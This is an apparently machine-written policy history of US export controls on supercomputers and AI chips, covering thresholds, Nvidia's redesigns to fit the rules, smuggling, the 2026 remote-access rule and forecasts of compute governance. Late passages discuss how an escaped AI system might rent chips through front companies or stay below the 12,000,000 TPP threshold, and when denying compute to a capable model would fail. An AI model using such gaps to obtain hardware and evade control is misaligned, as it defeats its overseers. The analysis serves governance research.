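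The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2005), a chapter of its annual report on export controls, justified this by arguing that the threshold should be just above what risky buyers could already get from non-American sources. A threshold set this way preserves a gap between the best computers and the common ones, but it cannot restrict any particular level of performance for long, because controls on that level end as soon as the market reaches it.

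In January 2003, the government also stopped requiring licenses for general-purpose processors, except for countries it accused of supporting terrorism and for military users in countries such as China and Russia. By then, the same chips were being used in phones and personal computers as well as missile guidance.

### Linking ordinary computers together

A buyer could also get around the threshold legally by importing several smaller computers and connecting them. In late 2000 the limit for one machine was 28,000 MTOPS, while clusters had reached two and a half times that. By 2004 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, and sixteen of the fastest new desktops together had about that many.

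GAO concluded in 2000 that clusters had made the whole control system ineffective. It found them in ordinary universities, including Clemson in South Carolina and the Nehru Centre in India, a tier 3 country. Another Indian institution, which was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers that might divert equipment to weapons programs, was advertising its own cluster design. The White House mentioned clusters in its reports to Congress but did not consider them when it set the thresholds. GAO remarked that considering them would have revealed that the controls didn't work.

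The 70,000 MTOPS figure needs some caution because it is a theoretical speed. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that people around the world, including in China and India, knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. A supercomputer came with software that scheduled hundreds of jobs and moved data between disks, processors and archives. The owner of a homemade cluster had to do all this by hand. Some military problems also ran badly on clusters whatever the staff did. The controls may therefore still have added considerable work and delay for a hostile laboratory in 2000, even though they could no longer keep it from reaching a given number of MTOPS.

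In 2000 and 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board (which advises the Pentagon) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a think tank) all recommended that the government drop MTOPS altogether. It was less clear what to use instead. One idea was to control the switches and cables that join computers into a cluster. But McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that other countries also sold these fairly cheaply, and that the industry thought only some of the most advanced networking equipment could be controlled. Another idea was to count processors, but nobody could agree on what counted as a processor.

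### Foreign supply and industry pressure

Officials often said stricter controls would only hand the business to foreign companies. The evidence for this was rather weak in the 1990s. GAO looked for foreign suppliers in 1998 and found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Only three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide, and two of those had sold nothing to tier 3 countries. One German company had made several sales to those countries. Japan and Germany both had export controls much like the American ones.

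The tier 3 countries couldn't supply themselves either. According to a Department of Energy official, Russia had never built a computer with much more than 2,000 MTOPS, and observers put Russia three to ten years behind the West. India's best machines had about 2,000 MTOPS and China's about 2,500. China had announced one with 13,000, but American officials couldn't confirm it. The Indian and Chinese machines also ran on American processors.

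The Commerce Department replied that "foreign availability" was a Cold War concept. It argued that markets had become so open that officials should ask whether a computer was available anywhere in the world, including from American companies. This argument is somewhat circular, since American computers were common abroad partly because the government had allowed their export. Still, dealers and second-hand sales did put many of them beyond anyone's control. GAO pointed out that the department had told Congress that March that effective controls depended on foreign availability. The department was still saying this in 2005.

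Computer companies pressed for higher thresholds throughout. They argued that export sales paid for research, so a company that lost business to foreign rivals would eventually lose its technical lead too. They also said that the armed forces now depended on commercial technology. U.S. sales of computers and components to China were still modest in 2004, at $780 million, or 3% of U.S. exports of such goods.

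By January 2001 President Clinton wanted to end the controls because he saw no meaningful standard to base them on. He kept them because a 1997 law required it, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

The law also slowed threshold increases. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping a powerful computer to a tier 3 country, and the president could raise the threshold for these notices only six months after justifying the change to Congress. If performance doubles every 15 months, computers become 32% more powerful during that wait.

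### Increases without a security analysis

Whenever the president raised the threshold, the 1997 law required him to explain how available such computers were abroad, what military uses they could have, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO reviewed the explanations several times and concluded each time that officials had concentrated on foreign availability and neglected military uses and their effect on security.

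In August 2000, for example, the law required an account of all potential military uses of computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. The 1998 follow-up study had identified 172 military programs that ran on computers up to that level, 47 of them on computers between 20,000 and 28,000. According to GAO, the president's report mentioned 22. Defense officials had used only three of the study's ten categories because, they said, they lacked the resources for their own review. The report also assured Congress that most tier 2 and tier 3 countries could make little military use of such computers. But the study it relied on had said that its researchers asked the security agencies which countries could use them for what, and received few answers.

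A House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox reached similar conclusions about China in 1999. The Cox Committee had begun by investigating satellite launches and then examined other technology transfers. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary of its report, Chinese buyers had evaded the controls, American officials had not enforced them properly, and exporters generally didn't know what their customers did with the computers. Chinese users were also linking smaller machines together. The committee recommended that the intelligence agencies assess the threat from computer exports to China every year, and that the government test how well a computer worked in a cluster before allowing its export. It also recommended that the United States lower the thresholds again if China refused proper inspections.

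The Clinton administration agreed that sales to China should be for civilian purposes and that inspectors should be able to see how buyers used the machines. But it thought visits to every site would be wasteful and that no country would accept inspections without notice.

The critics had a point, but a limited one. If a computer is too common to control, that is reason enough to raise the threshold, whatever an analysis of the danger would show. But an analysis would still have helped the government decide how much to spend on enforcement near the threshold and what to do about the computers it no longer controlled. In 2000, GAO recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures it needed. Defense and Commerce replied that they were already studying such matters, but they couldn't produce any documents when GAO asked for them. By 2006, the Defense Department still hadn't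 carried out the recommendation.

The Department of Energy produced one useful analysis, in June 1998, two and a half years after the threshold rose to 7,000 MTOPS. According to GAO's summary, it concluded that a powerful computer's value to a nuclear weapons program depends on the weapon's complexity and, above all, on data from real tests. China stood to gain the most, particularly if a ban stopped further testing. Russia would gain less because it already had so much test experience. India and Pakistan might make better use of computers with 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because both had tested weapons that May. Test data are secret and don't become cheaper every year, so a shortage of data could prevent some uses even after the computers had become common.

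In 1998 GAO complained that nobody had proved the computers were uncontrollable. Two years later its complaint was that clusters made the controls unworkable. The two criticisms are compatible, but the first was a reason to keep the thresholds low until the government had better evidence, and the second was a reason to look for something to replace them.

### What the controls achieved

The controls probably worked best during the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues thought the controls had been effective "beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases of a hostile country secretly obtaining and using a Western supercomputer. The most powerful computer the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, did 94 million floating-point operations per second, while the Cray-1 could do 160 million. But the Soviet electronics industry was weak in any case, so it is hard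 to tell how much of this gap the controls explain.

India shows more clearly how denial affects a country that can respond. In 1986 its weather bureau received a Cray supercomputer on conditions that kept other scientists away from it. Indian researchers, fed up with the restrictions and the high price, built their own machines from commercial processors. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, the first supercomputer from a developing country, and within a few years there were more than 30 Param systems in India and abroad, including in Germany and Britain. Without the denial, India might not have developed a supercomputer industry. But in 1998 its machines reached only about 2,000 MTOPS, when Americans were selling far more powerful ones.

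After 1996 the government gave up most of its direct oversight. GAO found that approved export licenses for powerful computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge whether a customer was civilian or military, which was very difficult in China. Between January 1996 and September 1997 they shipped 77 such computers to China and 19 to India without individual licenses. Some exporters gave the government only the name of a reseller and didn't know who had finally bought the machine.

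Some of the computers went to weapons laboratories. Russia obtained 16 from IBM (17 by GAO's count) for Arzamas-16, the closed town where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, after the United States had refused several exports for nuclear purposes. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Washington first demanded the computers back, but after two years of negotiations it accepted their transfer to a new commercial computing center in the same town. In China, a military research institute in Changsha bought a computer from a Hong Kong distributor of Sun Microsystems in 1997, and it went back to the United States that November. The government could sometimes undo a sale it discovered, but these cases are no evidence about sales it never discovered.

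Inspectors couldn't keep up either. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, according to testimony that McLoughlin and Fergusson cite. Some of those computers had become so ordinary before anyone inspected them that the rules no longer covered them. China also refused access to some advanced computers with possible military uses.

By fiscal year 2004 the controls affected only a handful of very large machines. The Commerce Department approved eight licenses that year, worth $39.3 million, or about 0.1% of American computer exports. It refused two applications, together worth $90,000, both for converter boards rather than complete computers. These figures could understate the controls' effect, because companies may not apply when they expect a refusal.

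On the whole, the controls seem to have delayed the targeted countries' access to computing power and made computing more expensive and troublesome for them. The delay was long when only a few companies made the machines and technicians had to install them. It shrank to a few years or less once office computers used the same processors. Goodman and colleagues had recommended that the government use whatever delay remained, for instance by making sure that American scientists got new computers well before their foreign rivals.

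### A new unit in 2006

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of countries that had replaced CoCom, adopted a new measure of computer speed called adjusted peak performance. It is the number of additions and multiplications a computer can do per second on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits, multiplied by a weight that depends on the type of computer. The unit is the weighted teraflop, or one trillion weighted operations per second. In February 2006 the United States replaced its limit of 190,000 MTOPS with one of 0.75 weighted teraflops.

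The weights are higher for vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, so a vector computer reached the limit at a lower speed than an ordinary one. Vector computers were mostly specialized and expensive at the time, and officials hoped the weights would separate supercomputers built to order from commercial machines better than MTOPS had. In principle, a unit that discounts mass-market processors should also make a threshold last longer, because it depends less on the parts that spread fastest. However, the weights would need revision if the specialized design became common in mass-market processors.

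GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) raised the familiar objections. Officials had gathered plenty of data on computers around the world but couldn't document how they had chosen the 0.75 threshold. They had relied partly on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers whose owners report their own figures. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for countries such as China, India and Russia, with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them could have been exported without a license or conditions.

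The Defense Department answered that computers changed too quickly for anyone to list all their military uses. It added that a system lasts only three to six years, so many of the exported machines were already becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a computer too old for the American government might still be very useful to someone else. This is the same disagreement over relative and absolute dangers. A three-year-old computer does not threaten a country's lead, but it is still powerful enough for any weapon it was powerful enough for when new.

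The new unit, weighted teraflops, was also a poor measure of what AI would later require. It counts only calculations with numbers at least 64 bits long, and AI developers use much shorter ones. A chip could therefore be extremely good at training neural networks but score badly. The controls on AI chips that began in 2022 had to measure performance differently.

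## AI chip thresholds, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US government set a performance limit for AI chips sold to China, and four years later that number was still in the regulations. Earlier supercomputer thresholds had risen almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary machines kept reaching them, but the AI chip rules have changed for other reasons. The government first tightened them because Nvidia designed chips that stayed just within the limits. A new administration loosened them in 2025 and early 2026 because it wanted to sell to China. In November 2026 the government tightened them again, this time for chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

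### Performance and link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export a chip to China if the chip both scored 4,800 or more on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS would normally refuse the license.

Both thresholds closely match Nvidia's A100, the company's best AI chip until the H100 replaced it in 2022. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 times 16 is 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed matters most for training large models.

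BIS justified the rule by saying that China was using such chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and watch its citizens. China also deliberately shares technology between civilian companies and its armed forces, so an exporter could hardly tell a harmless customer from a military one. The same rule restricted the equipment for making advanced chips, because a ban on sales would achieve little if Chinese factories could make the chips themselves.

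In a public briefing that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said the United States had previously tried to keep a "relative" advantage over its competitors but now wanted as large a lead as possible. In the 1990s, officials had raised the threshold whenever foreign buyers could get better machines anyway. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to raise a threshold just because its own companies have made better chips.

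### Chips designed to fit the rules

Nvidia responded about a month later. Its A800 was an A100 with the links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and its H800 was an H100 with the same change. Both kept their full speed for AI arithmetic. The H800 scored 15,840, more than three times the performance limit, but Nvidia could sell it to China without a license because a chip needed one only if it reached both the performance and link-speed limits.

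The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped link speed from the definition and added a measure called performance density to prevent further workarounds, according to a law firm's summary, Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also replaced the early version of TPP with the current, more clearly defined one.

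Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimeters. If the rules limited only TPP, a designer could split one powerful chip into several smaller ones, each below 4,800, and the buyer could reconnect them. Splitting the chip lowers the TPP of each piece but leaves the density unchanged. The table shows the performance density at which a data-center chip needed a license, using numbers from the trade publication Export Compliance Daily.

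| TPP of the chip | License needed if the density is |
|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | never |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 or more |
| 4,800 or more | any |

BIS explained that some chips below the 2022 limit were still useful for training AI with military applications. The new rule limited a chip's performance relative to its area as well as its total performance. To avoid the license requirement, a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) just under 4,800 needed about 3,000 square millimeters of silicon, nearly four times as much as an H100.

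Nvidia responded with the H20, which it began selling in early 2024. The H20 does 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. It uses the H100's 814-square-millimeter chip with much of the arithmetic circuitry disabled, which gives it a density of 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold.

The change also restricted a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which had a TPP of about 5,300 but had escaped the 2022 rule because its links were slow. Nvidia then made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The restriction of a gaming card resembles what happened in 1993, when workstations reached the legal definition of a supercomputer. The later RTX 5090, which any gamer in America can buy, has a TPP of about 6,700, 40% above the limit. By Goodman and colleagues' tests, such a card is among the hardest hardware to control.

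BIS also extended the license requirement to several dozen other countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, where it expected to approve most applications. Chinese companies' foreign branches now faced the same refusals as their headquarters. In reply to a comment that the controls needed regular review, BIS agreed that some of the numbers might need to change over time but set no schedule. The older limit, measured in weighted teraflops, kept rising. It had started at 0.75 in 2006, and a commenter noted that it stood at 29 and would soon be 70.

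### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

In its last weeks, the Biden administration tried to control how many chips each country could have. It issued two narrower rules before or around the same time. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes new controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip designers needed for their own AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check their customers more carefully. A few months earlier, silicon that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in a processor from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

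The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept the existing definition of a restricted chip but extended the license requirement to exports to every country, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The United States and 18 close partners got broad exemptions, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could expect refusals. Most other countries would each get a quota of 790 million TPP through the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A company could also buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, outside the quota. The rule also covered the unpublished weights of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

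The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest training runs in the United States and allied countries. It was also the first of these rules to limit the total computing power a country could import. A cap on each chip's performance doesn't limit that total, because a buyer can order more chips.

Companies and allied governments protested the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one, and in the meantime exporters did not know which parts of the old rule still applied.

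### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025, without changing the published thresholds, the US government told Nvidia in a letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that such chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

The reference to memory speed was sensible because memory speed often limits inference, which means running a finished model. The H20 can read 4.0 trillion bytes per second from its memory, compared with about 3.4 trillion for the H100, so it was often as good as the H100 or better for inference. TPP did not reflect this because it measures only arithmetic speed, which Nvidia had reduced without slowing the memory.

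Three months later the administration said it would license H20 sales to China after all. Officials linked the decision to trade talks in which China agreed to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. They also argued that Chinese developers should keep depending on American technology, and that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best product. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

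By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip. Epoch AI's figures show H20 sales of $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025, $1.9 billion in the second, only $0.2 billion in the third, when the Americans were again willing to sell, and none in the fourth. The American ban and the Chinese discouragement both reduced Chinese purchases, but the sales figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

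### The terms for the H200

In January 2026 the government agreed to consider allowing sales of the H200 to China. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 6.7 times the H20's, and more and faster memory than either. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS would judge applications case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It would still normally refuse applications for chips above either limit.

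The rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so officials seem to have set the limits just above a particular product's specifications, as they did in 2002 for a popular server with 32 Itanium processors. The memory limit does show that BIS had learned from the H20.

The exporter had to certify quite a lot:

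- The chip was already on sale in the United States, and exports would not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers.
- The total TPP of that model sent to China would be at most half of what American customers had received.
- An independent American laboratory would test a sample from every shipment before it left the country.
- No military or weapons-related user would get the chips or be able to use them remotely, and the buyer would check its own customers.

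BIS wrote that these conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The 50% cap suits a relative danger, which depends on the size of the US lead. It does not protect against an absolute danger, because Chinese buyers can get more chips whenever Americans buy more. The cap also applies to each chip model separately, and Americans were already buying Blackwell chips that China could not have. At Epoch AI's prices, a dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H200. The government also put a 25% tariff on the H200s, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). If Chinese buyers paid the full tariff, a dollar they spent on H200s bought about a third as much performance as a dollar an American spent on GB300s.

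China was again slow to accept the chips. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s arrived in August 2026 for ByteDance and Tencent, and only because the Chinese government had issued import licenses case by case. The American licenses reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

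### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one abroad. Until November 2026, American rules restricted chip sales to Chinese companies worldwide but did much less to address a Malaysian data center that bought chips legally and rented them to a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, deals mainly with such rentals.

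Exporters now need a license if they know that restricted chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data center or across several networked into a single system. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after buying its chips. Data centers that already served them have 90 days to get a license. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempted the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products or posts, because it did not see the same danger in them.

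BIS said that Chinese companies could otherwise use rented chips to train and run models that help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. The rule also requires a license to send restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies' own facilities there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design is harmless, and it repeals the AI Diffusion Rule nearly two years after that rule was published.

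The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The interim rule has taken effect, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the threshold may still change.

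### How much hardware is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so it takes 758 of them, or about 95 servers with eight chips each, to exceed the threshold. Far fewer are needed with newer chips. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds.

| Hardware | TPP | Number needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 758 |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | 200 |
| Rack of 72 GB300s | about 4.3 million | 2.8 |
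| Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs | 10–14 million | about 1 |

The figure for Vera Rubin is a range because Nvidia gives one speed for training and a higher one for inference. At either speed, a single rack of Nvidia's newest chips roughly reaches the threshold.

The price follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. One unit of TPP is 10¹² bit-operations per second, so the threshold is 1.2 × 10¹⁹ of them:

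(1.2 × 10¹⁹) / (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ $8.6 million

If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, the same computing power will cost about $1.2 million at the end of 2030 ($8.6 million / 1.49⁵). At the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, 36% and 66%, it will cost $1.8 million and $0.7 million. These figures cover only the chips, not servers, buildings or power. The $8.6 million starting figure is based on an average that includes Google's and Amazon's cheap in-house chips, but the figure for the GB300 is almost the same, $8.5 million.

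The 12,000,000 TPP threshold affects companies that are serious about AI when that much computing power costs $8.6 million, but it would affect many ordinary businesses with a Chinese parent if the price fell to $1.2 million. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the price will reach half a million dollars in early 2033, about what many universities and corporate departments could spend on their own authority in the early 1990s.

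The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is the same amount of computing power in any year, so cheaper chips do not change what a customer below it can do, but better algorithms do. At 30% of their peak speed, 757 H100s perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. They would need almost three years to train GPT-4 and 14 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, then by the middle of 2028 a customer just below the threshold could take a year or less to train a model as good as one from a 10²⁶ run today. If they improve by only 50% a year, this would not be possible until 2033.

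The threshold already allows ample computing power for running a finished model. Those 95 servers could hold about 95 copies of Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, at 4 bits per parameter.

BIS will therefore face both pressures on the 1995 chart. If it leaves the threshold alone, more harmless customers will need licenses over time. If it raises the threshold as chips get cheaper, it will let through more computing power just as each operation becomes more useful.

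The license requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it is not clear that an escaped AI system would trigger the threshold, however many chips it rented. The rules might still help, because data centers now have to find out who owns the companies that rent from them. A system that rented chips through a front company would have to pass the same checks as a disguised Chinese customer. But a system that needed only a few dozen chips would be far below the amount at which the checks are required.

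### Why the limits moved

Most of the changes had more than one cause. The table gives the one that seems to have mattered most.

| Change | Number | Effect | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | new limit | chip progress |
| October 2023 | 4,800 TPP, or less for dense chips | stricter | product redesign |
| January 2025, AI Diffusion Rule | national quotas in TPP | stricter, never enforced | enforcement |
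| May 2025, rule abandoned | none | looser | diplomacy and industry pressure |
| April 2025, H20 letter | the H20's memory and link speed | stricter | product redesign |
| July 2025, H20 allowed | none | looser | diplomacy |
| January 2026, H200 terms | 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s | looser | diplomacy and trade |
| November 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP in total | stricter | enforcement |

Chip progress directly caused nearly every threshold change in the supercomputer era, but only the first change for AI chips, which had become good enough by 2022 to worry the government. It still affected later changes indirectly. The government would not have considered allowing H200 exports in 2023, when the H200 was about to become Nvidia's best chip, but by 2026 Nvidia had moved on to Blackwell and was preparing to ship Rubin.

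The move from 4,800 to 21,000 was a 4.4-fold increase in a little over three years, or about 57% a year, while price-performance grew by 49% a year. A threshold that followed price-performance would have reached about 17,700 in January 2026, so officials who wanted to trade with China and officials who only wanted to keep up with the market might have ended up with similar numbers. Unlike chips below the old thresholds, the H200 still needs a license, which comes with a long list of conditions.

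Sellers also behaved differently in the two periods. In the 1990s computer makers mostly lobbied for higher thresholds, and their ordinary products soon exceeded the existing limits. Nvidia lobbied too, but it also built special versions of its chips for China, which is worthwhile when one country spends billions of dollars a quarter. When a threshold is published, designers know exactly how good a product may be. BIS took a year to respond to the A800, and Nvidia announced a replacement within a few weeks. The H20 letter avoided this by giving no exact number in public, but other companies then had to guess the limit.

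The law now makes it easier to change export controls. In the late 1990s the president had to justify raising the threshold to Congress and then wait six months, which Congress later cut to 60 days. Under a 2018 law BIS can issue a rule without advance notice, and the H200 rule took effect on the day it was published. In 2023 BIS defended this speed, saying that a six-month delay for the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. The government can remove a control just as quickly. The legal threshold has therefore become a poor guide to the lower bound of controllability, since it can rise or fall without any change in the hardware.

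In 2000, GAO complained that buyers could get around the limit on each machine by linking ordinary machines into a cluster. The government has since begun to count total computing power, and the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule both add up all of a customer's chips. This works only if somebody knows how many chips the customer uses, which is easier for a company that rents out chips than for a manufacturer that ships them once.

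### What China has gone without

The H20 most clearly shows how much less performance per dollar a legal chip can offer. By Epoch AI's figures, it provided 32% of the H100's performance per dollar. In late 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips worldwide bought more than seven times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H20, a gap equal to about five years of progress at 49% a year. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, a developer could close that gap in about 13 months.

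Buyers spent about $18.5 billion on H20s from 2024 to 2025. The roughly 1.5 million chips they bought can do as much arithmetic as 224,000 H100s and read as many bytes per second from memory as 1.8 million H100s. At the 2025 price, the same money would have bought 710,000 H100s. So the 2023 threshold made training about three times as expensive for buyers who obeyed it, but it may have made some kinds of inference cheaper. A limit on arithmetic alone therefore restricts the wrong quantity if the aim is to deny an AI system the hardware to run copies of itself.

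Chinese companies have also made more of their own chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them were as fast as its Ascend 910C, they would equal about 158,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the world's stock in January 2026. Kessler was defending the controls, so he had a reason to prefer a low figure. By August 2026, according to James, Chinese chips dominated the home market. But the Chinese government had been keeping most foreign chips out, so Chinese chips could dominate even if there were too few to meet demand.

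Commenters had warned BIS about this in 2023, and one wrote that the controls had already given Chinese suppliers of materials a significant boost. BIS answered that it had targeted products China needed and could not make, and that it would watch for changes. India's experience with the Param supercomputer suggests that a determined country will build its own alternative but can remain several years behind.

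Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China illegally. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. That would be about 1.2 million chips if all were H100s, or fewer but faster chips if they were newer models. For comparison, AI chips worldwide drew more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, and companies have added many more since. The smuggling estimate relies partly on a gap between countries' trade statistics. Such gaps are normal, and these statistics also include ordinary servers, but the average price per machine was far too high for ordinary servers alone. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data, and outsiders cannot check its private sources. Even half its total, though, would be several times Kessler's figure for Huawei's output.

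On top of this, Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. There is no good public total, but the market's reaction to the November rule suggests that the amount is large. Within about two weeks, according to Nanos and colleagues, data centers with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, banks had paused loans for such projects, and server makers had told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not deliver existing orders. The rule does not stop Chinese companies from using data centers inside the United States.

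### Supporters and critics

People who favor tight controls blame the leaks on a lack of will. They think nobody has yet tried the controls properly, because each rule left an opening and the government itself then sold the H20 and the H200. On December 1, 2026, House members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for twelve hours. The Republican who led the session said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" his position on smuggling (Curi 2026, *Willful blindness*). Two days later, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang about smuggling. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that national security had been jeopardized, and its leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let it happen (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

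A commenter on the 2022 rule made a better argument for patience. Chips made outside China keep improving, so the pressure of a fixed limit on Chinese developers builds slowly, year by year. The H20's decline from a third of the H100's value to a seventh of the world average in under two years fits this argument well. The argument concerns China's distance from the frontier, and it holds only as long as Chinese buyers are actually limited to the permitted chips.

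Chatham House, a British think tank, argues by contrast that the policy treats chips as a permanent chokepoint when developers can increasingly get the same results from better algorithms. Its main example is DeepSeek. It adds that Washington's changes of direction make planning very hard for allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. In 2023, an American company warned through its member of Congress that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap American sellers left.

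The argument about better algorithms is weaker than Chatham House suggests. Better algorithms also help whoever has more chips, and Chatham House itself accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal because of a badly designed rule, so V3 is little evidence of what a well-designed rule would do. But the performance of Chinese models is strong evidence for the critics. In December 2026, after four years of controls, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the American frontier. It might have been level without the controls. It may also have depended on smuggled or rented chips, or been trained on American models' answers, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

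Morrison Foerster, which advises companies subject to the rules, says they have tightened steadily since 2022 despite the reversals. License requirements have indeed expanded to cover more products, countries and services. It is less clear that limits on the chips themselves have tightened, since a Chinese company could legally buy a better Nvidia chip in August 2026 than at any time since the H800.

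## Forecasts of how long denial would hold against a capable model

Few people have published an estimate of when denying compute to a capable AI system would stop working. Most forecasts address related questions, such as how long governments could still build controls into chips, how long two countries could keep to a pause, or how small a computer could match a human mind. Most also treat algorithmic progress as a trend that the system doesn't affect. That may be a mistake if the system can do AI research itself, and there is now some evidence that AI speeds up such research considerably.

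### Forecasts with and without dates

Sastry and colleagues wrote in a 2024 report that better chips and algorithms make compute "somewhat less governable" each year, but they did not forecast how long denial would work. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of that report, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue that a few companies will own the most capable models for as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, and that this lets governments regulate those companies through their hardware. They don't expect this to work for specialized models that need little compute. They also warn that a legal threshold such as 10²⁶ operations could go out of date fairly quickly, and Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that it has.

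According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), governments could require chipmakers to build in features that count operations or switch a chip off, but only while a few companies make all the advanced chips. Governments would lose that leverage by about 2032 in the paper's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in its optimistic one. Developing the features would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. A program that started in April 2026, when the paper came out, would finish between late 2031 and 2034, so a slow one would miss the pessimistic date by about two years.

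Both dates are judgments about how fast chipmaking will spread and how well people will learn to train models on scattered hardware. Eight months is too short to test them. The dates also concern the ability to install controls, and an escaped system could find enough hardware much sooner because the millions of chips already in use lack those controls.

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that controls on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He gives no date for this, but cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

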